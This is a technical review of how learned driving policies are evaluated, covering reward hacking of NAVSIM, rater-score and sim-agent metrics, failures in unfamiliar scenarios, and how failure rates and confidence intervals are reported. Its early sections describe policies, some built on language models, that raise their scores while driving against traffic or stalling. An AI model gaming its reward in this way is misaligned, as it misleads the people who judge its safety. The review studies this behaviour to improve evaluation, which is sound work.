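Both ReCogDrive policies scored higher after reinforcement learning but kept to their lane less well and drove against the traffic more often. The losses are modest except for the smaller model's large drop in lane keeping. Qwen-Drive's change in how often it drove against the traffic is too small to distinguish from zero. NoRD improved on all three measures, so training on an incomplete score does not necessarily worsen the behaviour that the score leaves out. NoRD started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. It also chooses its plans from a fixed set of human-like paths, which may have prevented such losses, though nobody has tested that explanation.

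A policy can exploit the gap without any training. TOAD, the search for high-scoring plans used with DrivoR, leaves the network unchanged. On 450 difficult scenes, one round of search raised the PDMS of the plan with the highest predicted score by 0.8 points but lowered its direction mark from 94 to 91. When a later version of TOAD used a score that included direction, the direction mark rose slightly. The two versions also differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with search preserving the qualities included in the score it maximises.

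Pass-or-fail marks do not show other changes that stay within their limits. Reinforcement learning raised the nuPlan score of the policy Plan-R1 from 85.5 to 88.9. The average peak in its forward jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose by 18%, but its comfort mark barely moved because nearly all drives were still within the limit. An increase of that size may not matter to a passenger, but the mark would also barely change after a much larger increase if the drives stayed within the limit.

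A plan can be much rougher than the motion NAVSIM scores, because the benchmark's controller does not follow the plan exactly. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but in the scored motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues also smoothed the zigzagging plans of another policy, DiffusionDriveV2. This removed about 70% of the variation in heading but changed the score by less than one point.

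### Gains that reversed when the controller changed

Zhu and colleagues tested in closed loop whether a controller makes rough plans harmless by smoothing the path the car drives, since only that path can hurt anyone. They used 288 scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in similar ones, and let each policy drive for four seconds with a new plan every half-second. In one condition, labelled tracking in the table, a controller followed the plan and a vehicle model limited how the car could move. In the other, labelled playback, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan said it would be half a second later. Both conditions used the same scenes, recorded traffic, scoring and first plan from the policy.

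| Policy | PDMS with tracking, before and after | PDMS with playback, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD (without and with search) | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

Reinforcement learning helped the first three policies a great deal under tracking but badly harmed them under playback. These changes are far larger than the uncertainty from the choice of scenes, and they involve unsafe events. After reinforcement learning, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 under tracking but rose from 26 to 111 under playback. In an earlier set of playback tests, ReCogDrive-2B's at-fault collisions rose from 15 to 63 in 286 scenes.

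Qwen-Drive's logs from those earlier tests show how the failures developed. After reinforcement learning, 83% of its plans included slowing down. But half a second later the policy made a new plan, which on average set a speed 2.2 metres per second higher than the old plan had set for the same moment. All seven new plans raised the speed in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene for the version trained only by imitation. In one case the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second on its way into a junction and left the road, although most of its individual plans may have looked cautious. Tests of single plans would have missed this. When the researchers held the first plan fixed for the whole four seconds, switching from tracking to playback changed the score by only half a point.

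Playback is unrealistic because no real car can follow every plan exactly, so someone could reasonably dismiss the reversals. Zhu and colleagues say that a controller that makes a planner work well is not a flaw in the benchmark. But a real car won't have the simulator's controller either, so the safest reading is that the improvement belongs to the policy and that controller together, and that a developer who changes the controller has to test again. The experiment did not establish which property of the plans causes the reversal, and it covers only four-second drives among recorded traffic that cannot react, with one trained copy of each version.

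### Stalled traffic and a loophole in human ratings

Reward hacking can also affect the traffic that a policy meets in tests. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes simulated road users whose style an engineer can adjust, for example to make them drive more gently. One of the adjustable quantities, the speed return, subtracts points for movement, so a road user that stands still gets the best value. In an early version of the model, 76% of road users had stalled, so a driving policy tested among them would have faced mostly stationary traffic. That version would still have looked highly controllable, because it responded to the speed-return control six times as strongly as the final one. The researchers discovered the problem because they also tracked average speed and the share of road users that had stalled. Average speed was 61% of the recorded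 value in the early version and 95% in the final one.

Before training a policy on Waymo's rater feedback score, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways a policy could exploit it. The score compares a planned path with up to three paths that people have rated. It does this only at three and five seconds, so a plan could deviate from the rated paths between those times. It also uses whichever rated path gives the best result, so a policy could learn to match the easiest one. For training, they compared the paths at every second from one to five and replaced the best match with an average whose weights depend only on the human ratings. For evaluation, they kept Waymo's standard score and used 100 driving sequences left out of reinforcement learning.

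The policy started at 7.70 on those sequences. Training on the standard score raised it to 7.99, and training on the altered score raised it to 8.21. Nearly all of the altered score's advantage came from the weighted average. Checking more points made no difference by itself (7.97), but the standard score ignores the extra points, so it would not reflect any improvement in the paths between them. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 100 sequences to choose the settings and decide when to stop training.

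In one training variant, the score kept rising on the training sequences while it fell on the other 100. The paper calls this the standard sign of reward hacking, but ordinary overfitting, in which a policy learns the peculiarities of its training scenes, would produce the same pattern.

### Keeping some measures out of training

Testing on new scenes is a good check against overfitting, but it does not protect against a flaw in the scoring formula, because the same formula is used in every scene. PDMS does not penalise a wrong-way plan, even in a new scene. An evaluator therefore also needs withheld measures, which are quantities not used to train the policy or to choose between versions of it.

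A policy trained on PDMS could also be checked for the distance it drives against traffic, its strongest jerk and the number of times it leaves the road under a different controller. Such checks can reveal differences that PDMS misses. After reinforcement learning, PDMS rose for both ReCogDrive-2B and NoRD, but only NoRD also improved on navhard, NAVSIM's two-stage test. NoRD's navhard score rose from 17.8 to 25.7, while ReCogDrive-2B's fell from 27.8 to 27.0 despite its clear gain in PDMS.

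Developers should record the measures as continuous values where possible, because a change inside the passing range may be the first sign of trouble. Before training starts, they can also test the score with constructed pairs like the wrong-way plans, by deliberately worsening one aspect of a plan and checking whether the score falls.

All these checks need to be repeated after training. A score that separates good from bad driving among the policies it was validated on can fail on policies trained to raise it, because those policies drive differently. For example, the rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores was measured on eight policies and may not hold for policies trained directly on PDMS.

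When a withheld measure reveals a fault, adding that measure to the reward is often the best way to fix the fault, as TOAD's improved direction mark suggests. But the measure then stops being independent evidence, and the evaluator needs another. A measure also loses its independence, more slowly, if developers only look at its results. Suppose they test 20 versions of a policy in 200 trials each, and every version has a true unsafe-trial rate of 5%. By luck alone, the best-looking version will show a rate of about 2.4% on average. If the developers release that version and quote that figure, they have optimised the measure without training on it. A fresh set of trials, run once after they choose, would bring the estimate back to about 5%.

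## How do learned drivers fail in unfamiliar environments?

A policy that does well in new trials on familiar kinds of road can still fail on a kind that was not in its training. An unfamiliar environment, often called out-of-distribution, is a test situation that differs from the training situations in a stated way. The generalisation gap is the change in a metric, such as the unsafe-trial rate, between familiar and unfamiliar situations.

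Suppose a policy has learned to get past broken-down trucks in one simulated town by day. An evaluator could move the truck to a new town with different lanes and junctions, or keep the town and add snow or darkness. The evaluator could also change how the obstacle looks by replacing the truck with hay bales, make it block both lanes, or change how oncoming drivers behave so that they don't slow down. The policy's old manoeuvre still works in snow if the policy recognises the truck, but it is wrong on a fully blocked road, where the policy has to do something it may never have practised.

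### Tests that repeat the training

CARLA tests have included new towns and new weather since the first experiments in 2017. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, credit the simulator with making these tests popular. They also note that the policies in the NoCrash study performed much worse in new towns and bad weather, even when they seemed to do well in familiar conditions.

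The staged hazards have changed much less. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, point out that the main CARLA benchmarks usually test policies on the same types of scenario they trained on, built from a small set of objects. For example, CARLA's standard parked-car scenario always puts the car in the same position. A policy that has only learned to swerve when that car appears in that place can pass, and it gets the same score as one that has learned to steer round solid objects in general.

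### Solved and catastrophic trials

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested agents in the lava world mentioned earlier, a five-by-five grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for entering the lava and got nothing if it ran out of its 50 steps. They reported the share of grids solved separately from the share that ended in lava, and counted timeouts as neither.

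Agents that performed perfectly on a limited number of training grids still walked into lava on new grids from the same generator. The dangers and rules stayed the same, and only the arrangement was new. This happened with DQN, a standard learning algorithm, even after training on 1,000 grids.

Two changes reduced these catastrophes considerably, even with few training grids. One was an ensemble, in which nine separately trained networks rate each action and the agent follows their average, so one network's mistake matters less. The other was a blocker, a classifier trained to recognize actions that lead straight into lava. If the blocker classifies the agent's preferred action as too dangerous, the agent tries its next choice. If the blocker rejects every action, the trial ends. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents with the blocker solved fewer new grids than unmodified agents,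 possibly because it blocked harmless moves.

Similar methods hardly helped in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. An ensemble of five agents fell in about as often as a single agent. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues suspect the reason is the delay between the mistake and the harm. In CoinRun, the agent lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and can't avoid it once in the air, whereas in the grid it is in the lava one step after the wrong move.

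They did not test this explanation directly, but another of their results fits it. They tried to predict falls from the five agents' estimates of how well the game was going. Falls were much easier to predict one step ahead than within the next ten steps, and disagreement between the agents was most useful for the short-range predictions. The CoinRun reward also didn't treat falling as worse than timing out, since the agent lost 5 points for either.

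Driving is more like CoinRun than the grid because a crash can become unavoidable well before contact. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is still at full speed 24 metres from a wall, braking can no longer prevent the crash. At that speed, the impact is 1.2 seconds away, or 24 steps of CARLA's usual loop. A blocker that recognises only the last action before contact would react too late.

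### Matched routes in Fail2Drive

Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of routes in one CARLA town to distinguish failures caused by unfamiliarity from failures on routes that are simply hard. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic settings. One has a standard CARLA situation or an empty road, and the other has a variation from one of 17 new scenario classes, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The routes average only 219 metres, so researchers can usually trace each failure to one situation.

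The study tested seven learned policies and one rule-based expert, with three evaluation seeds each. The learned policies' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, which corresponds to a rise in unsuccessful trials from 37% to 52%.

| Policy | Main input | Unsuccessful on familiar routes | Unsuccessful on changed routes | Relative fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 60.9% | 68.6% | 19.7% |
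| UniAD | Six cameras | 63.7% | 72.4% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 48.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 29.3% | 43.3% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 20.7% | 45.0% | 30.6% |
| TF++ | Camera and lidar (a laser scanner) | 21.5% | 38.9% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 15.0% | 42.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based expert) | Exact state of the simulated town | 3.0% | 4.7% | 1.8% |

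Counting failures makes the change easier to see. SimLingo's success rate fell by 30.6%, but its failures more than doubled, from 62 to 135 in 300 trials. Similar relative falls in success rate can correspond to different increases in failures. TCP and HiP-AD both lost about a fifth of their successes, but TCP had 8 more failures per 100 trials and HiP-AD had 14 more. Orion had the smallest relative fall of the learned policies, yet it still failed more than half of the changed routes. Judging whether a given gap could be due to chance requires confidence intervals and statistical tests.

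The driving score fell less than the success rate for all seven learned policies. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, from 24.7 to 24.5, while its success rate fell by 19.7%. TCP's driving score is also lower than its success rate, which would be impossible if every successful trial scored 100. The driving score must therefore include a deduction that doesn't affect the success rate, most likely the penalty for slow driving. If slowness has already reduced a drive's score to 24, hitting a vehicle lowers it by about 10 points, compared with 40 for a drive that would otherwise score 100, so TCP could fail many more routes without much change in its average score.

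The rule-based expert succeeded in 95.3% of trials, which shows that the changed routes can be driven. Because the researchers extended the expert to handle the new situations, its small gap is not evidence that hand-written rules generalise better. The expert also receives the exact state of the town, so its success doesn't show that a camera provides enough information.

### Which cues had the policies learned?

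The 17 scenario classes fall into four groups. For each group, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine driving score and success rate in a harmonic mean, which is zero if no trial succeeds. The table shows the average relative drop for the four policies that did best on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0.

| What the changed route requires | Example | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on as normal | Roadworks in a neighbouring lane | 4.4% |
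| Slowing or stopping for something that looks different | An animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Steering round something that looks different | A parked car at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| Behaving in a new way | Waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |

The policies often relied on particular objects to steer round roadworks. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TF++'s score fell from 33.15 to zero. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones, and its score fell from 100 to zero without them, even though the warning sign was still there and the policy received the sign's exact position. On routes with entirely new obstacles, none of the four policies scored above 23. The obstacles were clearly visible, and many came from the same collection of objects as CARLA's originals.

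Some cues involved other road users. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did. HiP-AD and TF++ reacted correctly more often to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, perhaps because long legs look more like a pedestrian's.

A wrong cue doesn't always cause a failure. TF++ and HiP-AD often detected an oddly parked car at the usual angle, but sometimes still got past it. On other routes, PlanT 2.0 swerved to avoid a mailbox on the centre line, even though the mailbox wasn't in its way, which put it at risk of hitting another vehicle.

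The worst results came from blocked roads. Trucks, vans or hay bales closed the road for 60 seconds, and the policy only had to stop and wait until the simulator removed them. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, although the policy was given the obstacles' positions. TF++'s score fell least, by 26.7%, but it still did not stop reliably. In one case it detected a vehicle in its path but planned to continue at full speed.

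In another version, a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. All four policies' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo planned a path into the pictured road and identified a car in the picture. But the picture can't explain every failure, because one wall was plain brick and no policy succeeded there either.

For these blocked roads, the familiar route in the pair has no hazard. The 53.6% fall therefore combines the effect of an unfamiliar hazard with the effect of having any hazard, two effects the matched design was meant to separate. This is hard to avoid when the standard scenarios contain no fully blocked road to compare with. The routes with replaced obstacles are better matched, but the unfamiliar version can still be easier or harder than the familiar one. UniAD's combined score rose from about 7 to 13 when unfamiliar obstacles replaced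 familiar ones, and Orion's rose from about 23 to 34.

### How many of the failures were unsafe?

Some of the unsuccessful trials were unsafe and others were not, but the *Fail2Drive* paper doesn't give the overall split. SimLingo failed in both ways. When pedestrians were walking along the road ahead, it collided in 87% of cases. When snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign, it still stopped, but often too far from the line. CARLA counted this as a stop-sign infraction, and the share of trials with one rose from 6% to 33%.

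SimLingo's 135 failures on changed routes could therefore include anything from a few dozen collisions to more than a hundred. Other evaluators can find out how many, because Gerstenecker and colleagues have released their code and data, and CARLA logs collisions separately. Figures for a single scenario class will still be rough, because the 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes. Each class has about six changed routes, so three seeds give fewer than 20 trials.

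On the blocked roads, a policy that stops and waits can still succeed once the road clears, whereas a car behind the broken-down truck stays stuck until the software ends the trial. A policy that stops safely at a blocked road but never sets off again still counts as a failure.

### Changes of place, season and light

Mallak and Maalouf studied simpler driving but varied the surroundings more systematically. They used VISTA, a simulator that creates its camera views from recordings of real drives. They described each environment by five factors: rural or urban, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained most policies on rural roads on dry summer days with cars, then changed one, two or three factors in the tests.

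A trial lasts 200 steps (less than seven seconds at 30 steps per second) and succeeds if nothing ends it early. The researchers logged collisions, lane departures and driving off the road, but they discuss their results as success rates. As with *Fail2Drive*, these rates don't distinguish a crash from a drift out of the lane.

| Single change | Average relative fall in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
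| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |

These figures agree with *Fail2Drive* in one respect, since replacing a familiar road user with an animal caused only a moderate loss in both studies. The much larger fall of 84.6% from autumn to spring is less convincing. The only autumn-trained policy described in the paper learned from a single recording, so the fall may be due more to that policy's limited training than to the change of season.

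The researchers also found that the effects of combined changes do not add up. Moving from rural roads by day to urban roads at night lowered success by 28.6%, slightly less than either change alone. They suggest street lighting may restore some of the visible edges. Another possible reason is that VISTA's scenes come from real recordings, so a night-time test probably uses a different street as well as different light. The matched routes in *Fail2Drive* keep the street the same.

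Their best policy used image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model of images and language. It succeeded in 60.6% of trials on dry urban roads by day, 84.8% on urban roads at night, and 80.7% on urban roads in the rain. City driving is unlikely to be that much easier in the dark, so the particular recordings probably account for part of the difference.

The averages by number of changes also depend on which settings they cover. The BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 89.0% of trials with one change, 87.6% with two and 89.8% with three. The first average covers five settings and the last only three, none of them an urban road in dry daylight, so the similar figures don't establish that the policy is stable. An average of almost 90% also includes a setting in which the policy failed four trials in ten. Evaluations should report robustness as a function of what changed, as the paper's title recommends,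 and safety evaluations should also list the worst setting separately.

### Changes in how other drivers behave

Even on a road that looks familiar, a learned driver can meet people who drive differently from the cars it trained with. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, using policies trained by self-play, where one policy controls every car and so learns only among copies of itself. The policies received the positions of nearby cars and road edges directly, so they could not fail by misrecognising objects in camera images.

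The researchers took 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. They tested the same policy in each scene among different kinds of simulated drivers. A trial ended when the car reached its goal, hit another road user, left the road or ran out of time. The last column covers all endings not counted in the other columns, including driving off the road, running out of time and collisions that were not the policy's fault.

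| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collision | Reached goal | Other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% | 2.6% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% | 96.2% | 2.9% |
| Normal drivers | 3.4% | 88.8% | 7.8% |
| Rule-based drivers | 4.0% | 80.2% | 15.8% |
| Drivers that imitate people | 4.6% | 81.5% | 13.9% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 76.0% | 18.1% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% | 15.1% |

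The policy caused eight times as many collisions among rule-based drivers as among copies of itself. The table also separates collisions from other failures, which the published *Fail2Drive* results do not. The share of trials in which the policy did not reach the goal rose by 16.7 percentage points, but at-fault collisions account for only 3.5 of those points.

Cautious traffic led to more collisions than aggressive traffic, probably because it differed more from the traffic the tested policy trained with. The aggressive drivers come from another self-play policy whose reward, with the settings used here, gives little or no weight to comfort and lane position. The tested policy's reward includes neither, so the aggressive drivers probably resemble its training traffic. Cautious drivers hesitate and yield more.

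Recorded cars can't react to the ego vehicle, so the 21.2% for replayed recordings is not purely a generalisation gap. But unresponsive traffic is worse for some policies than for others. A policy trained to imitate the recorded drivers caused collisions in 8.7% of replayed trials, compared with 14.3% among rule-based drivers. It reached the goal less often than the self-play policy in both settings, so it isn't better on every measure. Each policy had trouble with some traffic that differed from its training.

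Distelzweig and colleagues also tested a rule-based planner called PDM. Among rule-based drivers, it caused collisions in 1.7% of trials but reached the goal in only 24.8%. They built a hybrid that uses PDM when it has an acceptable plan and the self-play policy otherwise. The hybrid caused collisions in 0.5% of trials and reached the goal in 66.7%, compared with 4.0% and 80.2% for the self-play policy alone. When the surrounding vehicles replayed recordings, the hybrid still caused collisions in 14.6% of trials. The benchmark has no traffic lights or stop signs, so these figures cover only part of ordinary driving.

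### Does more training narrow the gap?

Longer training did not help the self-play policies drive safely among rule-based drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues trained the policies for 100 billion steps, counted across all the cars, and tested saved versions along the way. When a policy drove among copies of itself, collisions stayed near zero throughout training, at least with the simpler of two rewards. When it drove among rule-based drivers, collisions were about ten times as frequent and did not fall steadily with training.

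More varied training looks more promising. Distelzweig and colleagues describe GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system that trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres with randomly varied rewards, so that its drivers developed different styles. They credit this approach with producing robust policies, but GigaFlow combined variety with enormous scale, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

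The VISTA study found a similar result on a smaller scale. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 percentage points from increasing the training recordings from 5 to 14, but that comparison also switches from spring to summer training data. With summer data in both cases, the average success rate in unfamiliar settings rose 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. In a separate test, adding rural summer nights to the BLIP-2 policy's training raised its success rate on dry urban roads by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, while its success rate in the original training setting fell from 100% to 98.3%.

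### Does pretraining on images and language help?

Results from the two simulators seem to conflict on whether large pretrained models help policies drive in unfamiliar settings. In VISTA, a small policy averaged 57.2% success in such settings when trained without a pretrained model, 88.5% with image features from BLIP-2, and 86.4% with features from CLIP. Both models learned from images paired with text. In *Fail2Drive*, however, SimLingo had the second-largest relative drop in performance of the seven learned policies, even though it builds on a vision-language model.

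The tasks differ enough to explain much of this. A VISTA policy mostly has to keep driving along a road that looks different. General image features are well suited to that, but using them doesn't teach a policy to wait at a blocked road. Language may not be the main reason for the VISTA results either, because features from DINO, which learned from images alone, averaged 84.0%. The best features, from BLIP-2, were also extremely slow, taking about 2.4 seconds per decision. A simulator can be paused for that time, but a real car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 24 metres.

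SimLingo, which can generate text as it drives, often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there on the *Fail2Drive* routes with pedestrians walking ahead. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo with and without generated text on Bench2Drive. The text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small switch, also called BLUE, that turns text generation on only when it is likely to help. The switch reduced SimLingo's failure rate from 45% to 41% on the changed *Fail2Drive* routes and from 20.7% to 16.0% on familiar routes, so the gap between the two stayed about the same.

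### Does lidar help?

TF++ failed every trial with a picture of a road on a wall, even though it has lidar, which measures distances directly and should therefore detect the wall. On other routes, an obstacle was plainly visible in the lidar data, but the policy detected no object there because it had not learned to treat it as an obstacle.

Ling and colleagues also list *Fail2Drive* results for newer policies, which allow a broader comparison.

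| Policy | Sensors | Unsuccessful on familiar routes | Unsuccessful on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | Cameras and lidar | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| TFv6 | Cameras and lidar | 6.7% | 29.3% |
| BevAD | Cameras only | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| AlignDrive | Cameras only | 24.3% | 37.3% |

The two policies with lidar fail least often on the changed routes, but their failure rates rise by 20 and 23 percentage points, compared with 15 and 13 for the two without. Lidar is associated with fewer failures overall, but not with a smaller increase on changed routes. The policies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sensor.

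BridgeDrive, which ranked first, is also the policy that never stopped in any of the 12 runs where the gap between parked cars was too narrow. A policy can have a low failure rate across many kinds of change and still consistently behave dangerously in one of them, and these benchmarks aren't designed to search for such behavior.

PlanT 2.0 gives the best indication of what better sensors could achieve. It receives the exact position of every nearby object, which no real sensor can provide, but its success still fell proportionally more than that of the other six policies in the original experiment.

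## How should a failure rate be calculated and reported?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. Even with a fixed set of trials and a safety function applied to every log, the evaluator has to decide what to count as a failure and what to count as a chance to fail. Either decision can change which policy looks safer.

### What to count as a failure

The unsafe-trial rate counts an unsafe trial once, however many unsafe events it contains. Many papers report the total number of events instead. In the roadworks tests of *WZPlanner*, TF++ had 261 collisions in 228 drives, but this total doesn't show whether most drives had a collision or a few dozen drives had many.

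An average collision score doesn't show how many scenes ended in a collision. NAVSIM gives half credit to a plan that hits a static object, so an average of 98 could mean that 2% of plans hit another road user or that 4% hit something stationary. Zhu and colleagues therefore counted the scenes with an at-fault collision separately and divided by the number of scenes that both versions of a policy had driven.

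### Per trial, per kilometre or per hazard

Rates per trial are easy to understand, but they depend on trial length. If a policy has a 5% chance of an unsafe event in every kilometre, its unsafe-trial rate is 5% on one-kilometre routes and 40% on ten-kilometre routes. Such rates are comparable only if the routes are the same or very similar.

Dividing by distance removes this problem but fails when a car hardly moves. One policy variant in *Dreaming Across Towns* drove at 0.91 kilometres per hour in one of the two test towns. It covered 1.34 kilometres in 60 trials without ever reaching a destination, and its collision rate was 0.00 per kilometre. In the other town, the same variant had 0.61 collisions per kilometre, close to the 0.70 of a variant that drove at 28 kilometres per hour. Those two rates correspond to about one collision in 60 trials for the slow variant and four in 60 for the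 fast one.

A rate per kilometre also depends on how many hazards each kilometre contains. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, each 150 metres long with a difficult situation staged on it, so ten collisions across all the routes would be one every 3.3 kilometres. The same policy would probably have far fewer collisions per kilometre on an ordinary drive.

Dividing failures by the number of hazards met most directly measures how well a policy handles them. If a pedestrian steps into the road in 20 of 200 trials and the car hits four of them, the failure rate is 2% per trial but 20% per pedestrian. Counting hazards also shows when a test contained none. The roads in *Dreaming Across Towns* had no other traffic, so its low collision rates come from drives in which the car could not have hit a vehicle or a pedestrian.

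A failure rate per hazard met is hard to interpret because the policy partly determines which hazards it meets. If it gets stuck early in 10 of the 20 pedestrian trials, the pedestrians in those trials may never appear, and the rate would then leave them out. An evaluator should publish the number of hazards scheduled as well as the number met.

### Which runs to leave out

*WZPlanner* counted every drive that ended early because of the policy's own driving. When the simulator or the test software failed, the researchers reran the drive with the same settings and seed. These reruns completed the 17 routes missing from their first comparison, giving 912 results for four policies on 228 routes.

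The missing routes made a small difference. The camera-and-lidar version of the paper's own planner, BF++, rose from 64.4 to 64.5 points, and SimLingo rose from 59.3 to 60.5. BF++ still ranked first, but its lead fell from 5.1 points to 4.0.

Rerunning a drive is reasonable when the simulator fails at random, but less reasonable when the policy's driving makes a failure more likely. Bench2Drive scored such runs as zero for this reason. Bulat and colleagues found that CARLA drives can turn out differently even with the same seed, so a rerun may also go better than the interrupted drive would have. Publishing the number of simulator failures for each policy lets readers see whether one policy has suspiciously many.

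If trials that produced no result can't be rerun, the evaluator can calculate the failure rate under the best and worst assumptions about them. Suppose 200 trials were scheduled, ten produced no result, and ten of the other 190 were unsafe. The failure rate is 5.3% among the valid trials, but it would be 5% if all the missing trials were safe and 10% if all were unsafe.

### How uncertain is a rate from 200 trials?

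A policy that is unsafe in 10 of 200 trials has a measured failure rate of 5%. Another 200 trials might easily give 3% or 7%. If the trials are independent, the number of unsafe ones follows a binomial distribution, and the evaluator can calculate which true rates are consistent with the result.

The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n the number of trials. For 10 in 200, it runs from 2.0% to 8.0%. It works badly for rare events, and with no failures at all it shrinks to exactly zero, as if the test had proved the policy perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate for which the measured rate would lie within 1.96 standard deviations:

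[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives 2.7% to 9.0% for the same result. The upper limit is further from 5% than the lower one because 5% is much closer to the lowest possible rate, 0%, than to the highest, 100%.

When a test has no failures, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit. If the true unsafe-trial rate is q, the probability of n safe trials in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately 3/n:

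| Trials without an unsafe event | Upper limit on the true rate (95%) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 200 trials with no unsafe ones, a true rate of one unsafe trial in 67 (1.5%) is still plausible. Wilson's formula gives a slightly higher limit of 1.9%, mainly because it is two-sided and leaves 2.5% of the probability above the limit instead of 5%. Showing that a policy fails less than once in tens of thousands of trials requires other methods.

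The same rule works for distance. In one test town in *Dreaming Across Towns*, the five policies trained with the best method drove about 33 kilometres in total on empty roads without a collision. Their average collision rate could still be as high as 3/33 per kilometre, or one collision every 11 kilometres.

### Why ten drives on one route are not ten tests

These formulas apply only if each trial gives new information. Suppose the 200 clean trials consist of 20 routes driven ten times each. If the policy drives a given route the same way every time, the nine repeats add nothing, and the evaluator has only 20 trials. The upper limit is then 14% instead of 1.5%.

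Most cases lie somewhere between. If every route has m trials and the outcomes on one route have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fail2Drive's 300 trials on changed routes, for example, are 100 routes driven three times each. If ρ were 0.8, they would be worth about 115 independent trials, and the interval around SimLingo's 45% failure rate would widen from 39–51% to 36–54%.

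*Dreaming Across Towns* shows how strongly success can depend on the route. Each policy drove 60 trials per town, all on just six routes. In the harder town, a policy type trained with altered camera images succeeded in 98% of trials on one route, 74% on another and 0% on the other four. The paper reports this policy type's overall success rate in that town as 29.5%, with an interval from 27.6% to 31.4%.

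That interval is correct for the paper's stated purpose, which is to show how much the result varies when the same method trains a new policy. It does not measure how well the policy would do on a route outside the six tested. Treating the six routes as the sample gives an interval from zero to about 76%, so the test provides very little information about the rest of the town.

A common way to account for repeated trials on the same route is to bootstrap by route. The evaluator draws routes at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many routes as the test set, including all of a route's trials each time it is drawn. The evaluator then recalculates the failure rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

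*WZPlanner* did this with 10,000 repetitions. Each of its 64 road layouts appeared in several weather conditions, so it kept all the drives on one layout together. BF++ with lidar led SimLingo by 5.04 points in driving score, but the interval ran from −2.86 to 12.98. Treating every drive as independent would probably have given a narrower interval and more confidence than the data justify.

For benchmarks built from recordings, the resampling unit may need to be larger than a scene. Several NAVSIM scenes can come from one driving log, a continuous recording with the same road, light and traffic. Zhu and colleagues resampled by scene and then by whole log, and treated a change as supported only if both intervals lay on the same side of zero.

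The bootstrap is unreliable with only six routes. If no failures were observed, every resample also has a failure rate of zero. The evaluator can then use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper confidence bound, where a cautious choice of n is the number of different routes.

### Traffic seeds and training seeds

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a program makes. Papers often report using three seeds without making clear which random choices those seeds fixed.

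Traffic seeds change what other road users do, so testing one trained policy on several of them shows how much its results depend on the traffic it happens to meet. Training seeds change the network's starting values and the order of its training data, so each one produces a different policy. Comparing these policies shows whether the training method reliably gives good results.

Deciding whether to release a particular policy mainly requires testing it on many routes and traffic seeds, since the policies from other training runs won't be used. Supporting a claim that a new method is better also requires several training seeds, because one good policy may be the result of luck.

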